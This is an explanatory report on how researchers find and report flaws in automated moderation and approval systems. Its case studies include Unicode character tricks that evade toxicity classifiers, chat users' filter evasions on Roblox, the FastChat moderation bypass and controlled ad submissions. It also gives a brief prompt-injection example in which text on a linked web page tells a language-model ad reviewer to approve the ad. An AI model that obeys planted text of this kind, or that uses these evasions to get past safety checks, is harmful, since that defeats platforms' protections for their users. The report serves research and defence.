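# Reporting Flaws in Platforms' Automated Moderation and Approval Systems

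## What are automated moderation and approval systems, and what counts as a flaw in one?

An automated moderation system is software, usually a trained classifier, that decides whether content or an account breaks a platform's rules. An automated approval system is software that grants requests, such as publishing an advertisement or an app, or changing the email address on an account. Large platforms use both because they handle more than human staff could check. People who use Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) from their owner, Meta. Some of the mistakes these systems make follow a pattern that an outsider can find and repeat. Security researchers report such patterns to the companies, mostly under rules that the software industry wrote for ordinary programming errors.

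### The moderation decision

When a user posts something, platforms often begin by comparing it with material they already know to be forbidden. A blocklist stops particular words, links or accounts. Hash matching reduces a file to a short string of characters and looks for that string in a database of strings made from banned files. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), distinguishes exact hashes, which change completely if one pixel changes, from hashes designed to give similar images similar strings.

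Matching only finds copies and near-copies. For new material the platform needs a classifier, a model that has learned from examples labelled by human reviewers. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the post breaks a given rule, and the platform sets thresholds on that score. In an example from TSPA, the system removes anything that scores above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. Posts with lower scores stay up.

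The software that scores a post is separate from the software that acts on the score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes an AI model that makes the prediction and a second system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to reviewers. Meta then trains the model on the reviewers' decisions. Users can appeal the outcome. Meta has since begun to move towards what it calls AI-first enforcement, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision when someone appeals against having their account disabled.

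A moderation classifier can score well and still be wrong about most of the content it flags, because violations are rare. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other images makes 950 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones. Its recall, the proportion of violations it catches, is 95%, but its precision, the proportion of its flags that are correct, is only 16%. Accuracy, the proportion of all images judged correctly, doesn't reveal this problem. The classifier's accuracy is 99.5%, and a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't specify which measure to use.

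With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless images but misses more violations. Suppose it now catches 70% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless images.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 950 | 700 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 300 |
| Harmless images flagged | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Flags that are correct | 16% | about 88% |

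A platform can use both thresholds at once. It automatically removes the 800 images above the higher one and sends the 5,145 between the two to reviewers. Of those, 250 break the rules, roughly one in twenty. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the platform removes 1,050 images that day, of which 950, about 90%, broke the rules.

That last figure is the one to compare with companies' published figures, which also include the reviewers' work. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates this by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted against. So about nine in every hundred items that Facebook acted against broke no rule. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter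 of 2025. This percentage is much smaller because it is a share of all content, not just the content Meta acted against, but 0.1% of a hundred billion posts would still be a hundred million.

### The approval decision

An approval system runs a set of checks on a request, then grants or refuses it. Unlike a post, which usually stays up unless a moderation system acts, a request has no effect until the approval system grants it.

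Advertising is the best documented case. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, review begins automatically before an ad runs, relies mainly on automated tools and typically finishes within 24 hours. It may cover the ad's images, video, text and targeting, as well as the web page it links to. Advertisers who think a rejection was mistaken can request another review, and Meta may review approved ads again while they are running. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes a similar system for Google's ads, in which AI removes clear violations and flags harder cases for trained staff. Google also runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes in its Play store, uses generative AI to help its human reviewers, and checks apps again after publication.

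An ad reviewer, human or automated, mostly examines the ad itself. A request to change an account's password or email address contains nothing objectionable, so the decision depends on whether the person asking owns the account.

### Four ways to fail

A **bypass** is a technique that gets forbidden content or a forbidden request past an automated check. For example, a seller of counterfeit watches might discover that one simple edit to a photograph always brings its score below the threshold, and use it to get every later listing through. Bypasses also work on approval systems, as when a fraudulent advertiser finds a way to get every ad accepted.

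**Wrongful enforcement** is action against content or accounts that broke no rule. For example, a museum might lose its account because a classifier mistakes photographs of its marble statues for pornography. In a real case from March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours because they tweeted the word "Memphis". TSPA uses this case to show how far a single automated mistake can spread.

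An attacker can also cause wrongful enforcement by **deliberately triggering** the system against a victim. For example, a bakery owner might recruit forty acquaintances to report a rival's page for fraud on the same evening, so that a system that counts reports suspends the page. TSPA notes that Instagram users have blamed suspensions on mass false reports by scammers who wanted to take over their usernames and sell them. Its guide to automation models describes another method, tricking someone into posting a harmless file whose fingerprint matches that of a banned one. In such cases the classifier or matching tool may be working exactly as designed, so the flaw is easy to overlook in a test of accuracy.

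The remaining failure is an **approval granted to the wrong person**. Suppose a man who has left a travel agency asks an advertising platform's automated help desk to make him administrator of the agency's account. The system confirms that he once worked there and grants the request, without checking whether he still does.

### Faults in the model and faults in the code around it

Each of these failures can start in the model or in the ordinary software around it. A classifier trained mostly on English may mistake the name of the French town of Bitche for profanity, which is a fault in the model. If the classifier scores a post correctly but the enforcement software applies the wrong threshold, the fault is in the software.

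An incident at Instagram shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a flaw lies in the AI model or in the code around it. At the end of May 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool that helps locked-out users. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that the accounts included the Obama White House's. It quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who thought that AI chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff, which would make the model the weak point. Four days later, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, stated that the tool itself had worked as intended. It attributed the incident to a bug in a separate code path, which had let the system send a password reset link without properly checking that the email address supplied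 was the one on the account. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected.

Meta has an obvious interest in the second explanation, since it clears the AI product, but that explanation is still more useful to anyone designing such a system. Comparing two email addresses doesn't require a language model, and a working comparison would have blocked the reset link whatever happened in the conversation. Goldin's point about chatbots in general still holds, and it is a reason not to rely on the chatbot for the decisive check. Under both explanations, two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that had it.

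The distinction affects how a flaw can be repaired. Meta could switch the tool off on the day it found the problem and promise to correct the check before relaunching, but a fault in a model rarely has such a clear fix. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that the company may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, and that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of fault they have found, and company statements may not make it clear. Meta attributed a brief period in late 2025, when its wrongful removals more than doubled, to "a bug", without saying where the bug was.

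Two further terms apply to systems that use a language model, which is a model that reads and writes text. A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to produce something its developer's rules forbid. A prompt injection is text from a third party that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions. For example, if a language model reviews ads and the pages they link to, an advertiser could put text on one of those pages that the model treats as an instruction to approve the ad. This would be a bypass achieved through prompt injection. Platforms that use language models for moderation and approval are exposed to this technique, whereas older image classifiers are not, because they do not follow instructions.

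### Flaw, vulnerability, abuse risk, incident

The broadest term is flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Cattell and colleagues define it more narrowly as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. On a strict reading, this narrower definition excludes the missing email check at Instagram, which the broader one covers, because the missing check was not model behaviour.

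A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit against the security of a system or its users. The CVE programme, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, counts a flaw only if it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that data leaks, someone alters what they should not, or a service stops working. The Instagram bug fits this definition, but a bypass that lets hate speech through fits it badly, because no data leaks and the software keeps running.

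Google has a separate term, abuse risk, for a working product feature that people can misuse because its protections are too weak. Its example is a social app that lets users upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users. The remedy is usually a safeguard such as a quota, since removing the feature would take it away from everyone else. Google counts an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can scale up or affects privacy, and this condition also influences what it pays for.

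Longpre and colleagues use "incident" to mean a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a violation of policy, a definition they adopt from earlier work. A flaw may exist for years without causing an incident. The bug in Instagram's recovery tool was a vulnerability for as long as it was in the live system, and it led to an incident once strangers used it to take over accounts.

None of these definitions settles when a wrong decision deserves a report. Every classifier makes errors, and the operator in the earlier example should expect 50 missed violations and 4,995 wrong flags on a normal day. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report that one message got through is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may call for no more than new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easily repeated way round the filter.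 Similarly, a method that makes a classifier miss any image the attacker chooses is a reportable flaw, while one missed image is only an error. A person whose single post has disappeared should normally appeal, because a flaw report describes a way to produce many wrong decisions.

Some outcomes are so serious that the developer cannot accept even one. Other flaws appear only across many decisions, such as when wrong flags fall mostly on speakers of one language. To show these, a researcher needs a fair sample, which is particularly hard to get in moderation. Cattell and colleagues warn that a set of damning examples may not show a flaw in the system as a whole, and that a company may dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside can verify. The company holds the complete data, so an outsider who has found a real pattern may be unable to prove it.

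### The people involved

The researcher may be a professional bug hunter, an academic or a user who noticed something odd. The company that runs the system receives the report and triages it, first assessing whether it is valid, new and serious. Reports about moderation often do not belong clearly to one department. Google, for example, passes issues that are not security vulnerabilities but could still harm users to abuse specialists in its Trust & Safety team. Some companies accept reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme, a published channel with rules but no payment, and others through a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Each programme has a scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw it covers. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd host these programmes for companies. A coordinator passes reports between researchers and affected companies, which helps most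 when one flaw affects several companies. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Coordinators developed around coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after allowing time for a fix. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know that coordinators exist.

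## How do researchers find flaws in automated moderation?

To report a flaw in a moderation system, a researcher needs to find a repeatable pattern of wrong decisions without the scores, thresholds and logs that the company's engineers would check first. Outsiders have found such patterns by altering inputs and measuring what passes, observing large numbers of users, reading code the company has published, and collecting complaints from people whose accounts the system has penalized. Companies' responses have ranged from a detailed public explanation to no reply.

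### Altering inputs and measuring what passes

A researcher starts with material that a system already flags correctly, edits each item without changing its meaning to a human reader, and submits it again. The researcher then compares the share of edited items that pass with the share of unedited items that pass, because the system would have missed some items even without the edits.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) found flaws in text classifiers by altering the codes that computers use to store text. Two different sequences of codes can look the same on a screen. The researchers used four kinds of change: characters with no visible shape, letters from other alphabets that look like the originals, codes that change the order in which letters appear, and codes that delete a neighbouring letter. A person reading the altered sentence notices little or nothing,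 but the classifier processes the codes, so it receives what amounts to a different sentence.

A search program chose where to make the changes. It generated 32 altered versions of a sentence, sent them to the classifier, kept and recombined the ones that lowered the score most, and repeated this for at most ten rounds. The researchers allowed zero to five changes per sentence, with zero as the baseline. Much like a paying customer, they could submit as many versions as they liked but could not see inside the model.

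The first moderation tool the researchers tested was IBM's open-source toxicity classifier. On 250 sentences that people had labelled toxic, three of the four techniques reduced its performance by up to 75%. The fourth, invisible characters, had no effect, probably because the software that prepares text for the model discards them. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 50 sentences on Google's Perspective API, which websites use to score comments for toxicity. Every system in the study, which also covered translation and other language tasks, was vulnerable to at least three of the four techniques.

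In one example, altering a sentence lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. Under the thresholds in TSPA's example, the original would have gone to a human reviewer and the altered version would have stayed up.

On a live platform, a researcher usually sees only whether a post stays up, not its score. This may not hinder an attack much. On a separate task, judging how one sentence relates to another, the attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the researchers could see the model's probabilities and up to 79.6% when they could see only its final answer. A bigger difference between this experiment and a real platform is that the platform may strip out unusual characters before scoring a comment, which would prevent much of the problem. Boucher and colleagues tested the classifiers through the classifiers' own interfaces, so their results don't show which sites do this.

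They also proposed defences, including one that turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software, so that the model receives only what a person would see. In a test on a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion codes and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, which not every company would accept.

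In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) wrote that the companies had made "virtually no changes" more than two years after the team contacted them about the flaws. The exception was Google Translate, which had become robust to look-alike letters and invisible characters, but not to reordering codes. The team had written to contacts at each company because it did not expect bug bounties to cover flaws in machine learning.

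Boucher offers several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Most data scientists, unlike people who build operating systems, don't expect to ship repairs quickly. Even inside one company, the security and language-model staff can each expect the other to deal with the problem.

In the same thesis, Boucher also applied these encoding tricks to programming languages, so that a program could look harmless to a human reviewer and do something else when it ran. That report led to repairs in dozens of widely used programming tools. Companies may take a flaw less seriously when it is in a model, but the researchers also reported the two flaws differently. The programming report was a 99-day coordinated disclosure with a publication date, catalogue numbers and much more press coverage, while the classifier report went quietly to individual contacts. Either the kind of flaw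 or the way it was reported could explain much of the difference in response.

The experiment tested filters as they were in 2021, and Boucher's account covers the companies' response until about the end of 2023. Newer evidence on a deployed filter comes from people who were not researchers.

### Observing users at scale

A researcher can record what ordinary users write and look at what the filter lets through, instead of writing test inputs. This shows which evasions people use, including ones researchers would not have thought of. But someone must then decide, message by message, what the filter should have caught.

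*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) looks for flaws in chat moderation on a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children. Roblox's chat filter replaces text it flags with hash signs before other players see the message. The company offers no data feed for chat, and messages soon vanish from the screen, so the researchers recorded the chat window as video. They recorded 336 hours in 2024 and 2025 on public servers of four popular games, each in a version for ages 9 and over and another for 13 and over.

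Character-recognition software then turned the video into text. The moving game background made this hard, so the team had the software read several processed versions of each image and discarded low-confidence readings. On a hand-transcribed sample, the method recovered about 92% of messages, and the recovered text was about 97% similar to the original. The final collection held 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked something in 88,273 of the messages, or about 4%.

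To find what the filter had missed, the researchers divided the messages into blocks of 50 and had two people label a random sample of 2,000 blocks. Of the 1,967 blocks in English, they judged 287 unsafe, about 15%. The team used this sample to choose among four language models, which it ran on its own machines to avoid sending children's conversations to an outside company. The best model found 71% of the unsafe blocks, but fewer than a third of the blocks it flagged were unsafe.

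The team ran that model over the whole collection, then read the blocks it had flagged with high confidence, category by category, until they stopped finding new patterns. They confirmed 322 of the 440 blocks they read as unsafe. The share ranged from 37 of 40 for blocks about moving a conversation to another platform to 39 of 80 for sexual content. The confirmed cases included grooming, threats, harassment and requests for personal details, and in some of them one player pressed another for a home address.

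Kaushik and Hasan treat their findings as a lower bound because the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks. However, their definition of "unsafe" is broad. The model's instructions placed mild profanity, exchanging usernames for other platforms, and even talk about being gay or lesbian in the most serious category, so the totals mix grooming with conversations many people would find ordinary. The cases the researchers read and confirmed are much better evidence than the model's totals.

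To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven messages masked by the filter. They chose users from different games and included both more and less frequent offenders. After a block, these users split the text over several messages, reworded it, respelled it, used substitute words, replaced letters with symbols, or tried one variant after another until something passed. Boucher's search program did roughly the same thing automatically. The hash signs helped users evade the filter because they could immediately see which words it had caught.

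A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Kaushik and Hasan show this in a graph without giving a percentage, but the totals also suggest it, since users averaged less than one masked message each, while those studied closely had at least seven. The graph counts only messages that the filter caught, so it shows how concentrated detected violations were but doesn't directly measure how concentrated successful evasion was. Users who sent more messages would also have more of them masked. And since the team picked the 94 users because of their records, the study does not show what proportion of all Roblox users try to get round the filter.

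The researchers infer from these users' persistence that Roblox judges messages largely one by one, without considering what the same person has just written or how many of their earlier messages it has blocked. The evidence that it doesn't consider what a person has just written is strong, since text split across several messages kept getting through. The filter evidently uses some context within a message, because it sometimes masked whole phrases. The evidence that it doesn't consider earlier blocks is weaker, because a recording of the chat window would not show a warning or a later suspension.

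Reading every conversation as a whole would require far more computing power. The researchers therefore suggest that Roblox reserve a slower, more capable model for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times, and keep each user's count of masked messages from one game to the next. They also recommend using software to check messages for exact or near matches to known slang and misspellings, so that Roblox can use the language models for harder cases such as grooming.

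When the paper appeared in May 2026, the team was still disclosing its findings to Roblox, and the paper reports no reply from the company. By then, Roblox was facing child safety lawsuits in Kentucky and Los Angeles County, according to Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*. The lawsuits may make a public answer less likely.

The researchers collected children's conversations without asking them, an ethical problem that alteration tests avoid. Their university's ethics board approved this after a full review. The researchers replaced usernames with codes and kept the raw recordings on a drive with no network connection. They did not release the data, so nobody else can check their labels.

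### Reading published code

Companies sometimes publish their systems' source code, which lets researchers trace a message from submission to decision and check what each step passes to the next. This requires no test posts or data about other people. It can also identify the exact line of code at fault, which neither of the studies above could do.

FastChat is software used by a website where visitors ask two chatbots the same question and judge the answers. When a visitor sends a new message, the software should give its moderation filter the text of both conversations so far. In *LM-Sys FastChat <= 0.2.36 Content Moderation Bypass*, Eric-f (2026), a contributor to the vulnerability database VulDB, found three parts of the program that did not do this. In two of them, a copying mistake gave the filter the first model's conversation twice and left out the second model's. In the third, which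 handles anonymous comparisons involving images, the filter received only the visitor's newest message.

As a result, the second model could produce forbidden text that the filter never checked, as long as the visitor's next message looked harmless. A better classifier would not have helped, because the fault was in the code that supplied its input. Testers would have found nothing wrong if they had fed text straight into the classifier. If they had used the website, they might have noticed harmful text getting through, but they would probably have blamed the classifier.

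Eric-f submitted the report on 29 March 2026, and VulDB accepted it on 19 April for FastChat versions up to 0.2.36. Acceptance means that VulDB listed the flaw. The report includes no reply from FastChat's maintainers and doesn't measure how much harmful text passed in practice. Because the software is published, though, a researcher can install a private copy and test this without touching anyone else's service.

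In the other case, Twitter published much of the code that chooses what appears in users' feeds in spring 2023. The code reduced an account's reputation score when other users unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported it, so an organised group could lower a victim's score by doing these things together. Like the false reports against the bakery's rival, this deliberately triggers the system, but here the victim loses visibility and may never notice a decision.

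MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), the CVE catalogue entry dated 3 April 2023, describes the problem as a denial of service that attackers exploited in March and April of that year. Eight days later, the US government's vulnerability database added a severity assessment in NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*. According to the assessment, an attacker would need no account privileges and no action by the victim, and an attack would have a high impact on availability but none on confidentiality or integrity. Those ratings give a score of 7.5 out of 10 under the standard formula.

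Twitter disagreed that this was a vulnerability. Since 2 June 2023 the entry has carried the label "disputed" and the company's position that letting people block, mute and report accounts, and counting those actions in the ranking, is a deliberate design decision. That is reasonable when people act independently, since an account that thousands of them have blocked probably should reach fewer readers. But the complaint was about people coordinating to produce the same signal, which Twitter's statement does not address. Google's term "abuse risk", for a working feature with weak protections, fits the case better than the catalogue's term "denial of service", which usually means that a service stops working.

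A catalogue number is weak evidence that a flaw is real. When Boucher requested two for the programming-language flaws, he received them the same day after sending a correctly formatted email, and concluded that MITRE does not appear to judge whether a reported flaw is really a vulnerability. The evidence of real attacks on Twitter is also thin. The entry cites a public discussion on the code's GitHub page, a blog post, a few tweets and the code itself. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a field that lists exploitation as "none", which contradicts the entry's description.

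Readers of Twitter's code also had only part of the system. *awesome-twitter-algo*, igorbrigadir's guide to the release, notes that Twitter left out the data, parameters and configuration, as well as the trust and safety components. The code therefore showed that blocks and reports counted against an account, but it was a poor basis for estimating how many would do serious harm. The LessWrong post *More on Twitter and Algorithms* notes that the company had at least a month to prepare and could have made its systems more presentable before publishing them. The post offers no evidence that Twitter did so, and the code alone could not show whether it had.

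### Collecting user complaints

When researchers can't see a system's code and testing it is risky, they can collect public complaints, sort them by what each person had posted, and look for a shared feature. This works best for finding wrongful enforcement, because people who lose an account tend to complain, while people who get forbidden content past a filter keep quiet.

In early July 2026, users of the chat platform Discord complained that it had banned them for posting harmless pictures. In *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, 楊 (2026) credits an X user called Tall Cow with first exposing that the pictures all contained grids, such as spreadsheets, chessboards, Minecraft inventory screens, and the grey and white checks that indicate a transparent background. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports that one user said Discord had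 permanently suspended their account for alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot.

Discord responded in a series of posts on X, which donn (2026) copied to a discussion forum in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. Its systems compare uploads with known harmful material. Because this matching can flag innocent pictures, a member of staff always reviews the result. During the review, the system should only stop the user from uploading anything more, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug kept the ban in place after staff cleared the account. Discord counted around 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement, and 200 more over the following weekend. It said it had restored them all and was working on better safeguards.

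LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) both describe a glitch that skipped human review. Discord says the reviews took place, but accounts were banned beforehand and stayed banned even after reviewers cleared them. If that is right, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, and for about two months nobody at the company noticed the problem, or at least nobody fixed it.

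The pattern that users found, grid-like images, also explains fewer of the bans than most headlines suggest. GMX, a news site, quotes Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, as apologising for about 200 bans over grid-like images that weekend and about 8,000 since May over "other benign images". On those figures, grids account for roughly one ban in forty. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), for example, attributes all of them to grids.

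The users were right about the pattern they had found, and it led to the discovery of a much larger problem they had not identified. Some 8,000 bans over two months, spread across many kinds of picture, attracted little attention. Then 200 bans in a weekend, over pictures that were obviously alike, drew a public reply. Complaints seem to reveal flaws that are sudden and easy to describe, which are not necessarily the biggest. Embarrassment may also have hidden some of the other bans, since few people want to announce that a company has accused them of sharing child abuse material.

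The complaints also did not show why grids set off the system. PetaPixel describes how such matching typically works: the software converts a picture to grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is relative to its neighbours. A picture that already consists of regular squares might produce a record close to one in the database. LEVEL UP mentions another theory, that offenders had used grid layouts to disguise illegal images. Discord has confirmed neither theory. An outside researcher could hardly check, because the law restricts possession of the reference images and every test upload would put an account at risk.

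LEVEL UP also found users in the replies to Discord's statement who said they were still locked out. Discord may have missed them when it identified the accounts affected by the bug, or their bans may have had another cause. Only someone with Discord's records could tell which.

### What can an outsider establish?

The table sets out what each method can establish and which questions only the company can answer.

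| Method | What an outsider can establish | What needs the company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Altering inputs | A bypass exists, and how well it works on a chosen set of items | Whether other checks would stop it, and how many people use it |
| Observing users | Which violations and evasions occur in the places observed | What penalties followed, and how common the problem is elsewhere |
| Reading code | The exact cause of a fault in the published version | Whether the live system runs the same code, and with what settings |
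| Collecting complaints | Wrongful enforcement is happening, and what some of the cases share | How many accounts it affected, and why |

Researchers can close some of these gaps by combining methods. Watching Roblox users produced a list of evasions, and an alteration test could measure how well each one works by comparing altered messages with unaltered ones. Sending such messages through a children's chat service would raise ethical problems, so the test would need the company's cooperation or a private copy of the filter. Complaints can also suggest hypotheses to test in a platform's code, but only if the relevant part is public. Twitter's published code left out the trust and safety components.

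None of the methods gives an outsider the total number of decisions a system makes. Without that number, nobody can calculate the platform's overall error rate. Discord reported 8,400 wrongful bans but not the number of correct bans over the same period, so the wrongful bans could be a tiny fraction of its enforcement or a large one.

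## How do researchers find flaws in automated approval?

An approval system has to respond to every request, so it is easier to test than a moderation system. A researcher who submits a forbidden advertisement usually learns within a day whether the platform accepts it, and can cancel the ad before anyone sees it. Requests to change an account are more dangerous to test, because a wrong approval can give one person control of another's account. Such approvals led to the Instagram takeovers of 2026, and there is no public record of a researcher reporting the flaw beforehand.

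### Controlled submission

In a controlled submission, a researcher writes an item that breaks the platform's published rules, submits it through the ordinary form, records whether the platform approves it, and withdraws it before the public sees it. Advertising suits this method because an advertiser can schedule an ad for a later date and cancel it after approval. The violation has to be clear, because approval of a borderline ad is weak evidence of a flaw.

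Before the 2024 European elections, the campaign group Global Witness submitted 16 ads containing election disinformation to each of three platforms in Ireland. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube rejected most and X stopped them all. YouTube had done far worse in similar tests in Brazil in 2022 and India earlier in 2024, where it approved every ad, so a platform's good result in one country is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

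Researchers can repeat a test to see whether a company has fixed the flaw. In Brazil, Facebook approved all the disinformation ads that Global Witness first submitted. After the group told Facebook about the problem and tried again, it still approved between 20% and 50%, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S*. Cybersecurity for Democracy ran a similar experiment in the United States in 2022. New York University's ethics board reviewed the design and decided that it was not human subjects research.

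Researchers can also change one feature of an ad to learn what the system relies on. For Reset.Tech Australia's *Misinformation in paid-for advertising*, testers submitted 20 ads containing misinformation to Facebook, which approved 19 and rejected only the one they had voluntarily labelled as political. Reset.Tech concluded that Facebook's system appeared to depend entirely on what advertisers declared about themselves. One labelled ad is weak evidence for this, and submitting every ad both with and without the label would have been a much stronger test. In the same project, TikTok approved 70% of the ads it received, and X approved all 15.

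In a later test, reported in an article carried by LexisNexis, Reuters posted a financial ad on Meta's platforms in Britain and Australia without ticking the box that declares an ad to be for financial services. The ad ran in Britain until Reuters pulled it shortly after approval. In Australia, Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the financial regulator had authorised the advertiser. Meta could evidently recognise an undeclared financial ad, but it did so in only one of the two countries. The company credited improvements to its Australian verification process but did not explain them.

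None of these tests measures how often a platform approves bad ads in general. The testers wrote a small number of ads that deliberately broke the rules, and real fraudsters may write theirs more carefully. The test accounts were also new or unusual, which can affect the outcome. In 2022, TikTok suspended Global Witness's accounts during a test that used death threats against American election workers.

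### Certifying apps for voice assistants

Researchers have used the same method on app stores. Outside developers can write voice apps, called skills, for Amazon's Alexa, and Amazon certifies each one before it enters the store. Google ran a similar process for its Assistant. In a 2020 study, researchers submitted 234 skills that broke Amazon's rules, and all of them eventually passed.

The study mainly blamed Amazon's certification process rather than a faulty classifier. According to *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021), that process was largely manual and included little testing of what the skills said in reply to users. The survey recommends more automation, because software would apply the same checks to every skill. A controlled submission alone shows that a forbidden item got through, but not whether the fault lay with a person, a program or the instructions that either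 of them followed.

Voice apps are also hard to certify because a conversation can go in many directions. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) notes that testers try only a small subset of the possible conversations, and argues that the design of Amazon's and Google's platforms makes certification intractable. It cites comparisons which found that Google, like Amazon, had much to improve. Part of a skill, as Amazon calls its voice apps, runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change what it does after Amazon has approved it. The survey therefore recommends certifying a skill again whenever its developer changes it, and giving the platform access to the code on the developer's computers.

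According to *SkillScanner* (2023), the Alexa team usually responded to reports of forbidden skills by removing them from the store. This protects users from those skills but doesn't change the process that approved them. The SkillScanner tool, which checks a skill's code before submission, found a missing privacy policy or an invalid name in the code of 14 of 93 skills that had reached the store, but the published versions no longer had those faults. Amazon's certification may have rejected the skills until their developers corrected them. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because a missing document is much easier to spot than a harmful reply deep in a conversation.

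### Why an ad fails review matters too

The campaign group Ekō tested Meta and X shortly before the German election of February 2025. It submitted ten ads with hateful or violent messages and AI-generated pictures, including images of burning synagogues. X approved all ten. Meta approved five within 12 hours, according to heise online's *Before the election*, and Ekō withdrew the ads before they could appear.

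According to The Algemeiner's *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election*, Meta rejected five of the hateful ads because they might count as political or social advertising, which has its own requirements, and none for hate speech or incitement. The test therefore gives no evidence that Meta recognised any of the ads as hateful. A researcher who recorded only "approved" or "rejected" would have credited Meta with recognising half of them.

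### Do further checks catch what approval misses?

Companies often respond to these tests by saying that approval is only one stage of review. After Global Witness tested American election ads in October 2024, TikTok said it had wrongly approved four of them at the "first stage of moderation" but that they had not run, as Fortune (2024) reported. Meta told Ekō that it reviews ads in several layers, both before and after they go live. It also said that none of the ads had been published, and that its systems had disabled the advertiser's page before the company knew about the research.

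A controlled submission can neither confirm nor refute this reply, because the researcher withdraws the ad before any later check would have to catch it. Ekō's ads did not run, but that was because Ekō withdrew them. Meta's statement about the page is better evidence, since it means that some other check found the advertiser suspicious, but it doesn't show whether that check would have acted before people saw the ads.

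Answering that question requires looking at ads that ran. In a test published in December 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz let his own ads run. They promoted the kind of cryptocurrency scheme that Meta forbids, and he placed them through advertising agencies listed in Meta's partner directory. TechRound reports that the ads went live within minutes and after four days had drawn more than 100 clicks and dozens of messages from people who wanted to join. Horwitz told the people who responded that the ads were part of a journalistic test.

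The agencies mattered because Meta treats its official partners differently. If its software flags a partner's ad as suspicious, a person must review the ad before Meta takes it down, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Other advertisers get no such protection. In an early test without an agency, Horwitz found that the system shut down flagged ads at once. Meta's later checks can therefore work quickly, but a scammer may be able to avoid them by buying ads through an official partner. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted the partner directory and began reviewing some partners and the programme itself, according to BestMediaInfo's *How Meta's AI tools and partners enabled scam crypto ads*.

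This test shows more than a controlled submission does, but it exposed members of the public to a fake investment offer. Submitting images of child sexual abuse to see whether a platform approves them would be a crime, so the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit group, examined ads that other people had already run. It found more than 300 on Facebook and Instagram in 2026 that contained suspected AI-generated abuse material. Many of them promoted apps that make fake nude pictures.

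According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), the ads reached more than 29,000 people, or roughly 100 per ad. Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after it learned of the findings. Later checks therefore caught a large share of the ads, but only after they had passed review and run. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* adds that Meta ran dozens more ads with such images in the days after the clean-up.

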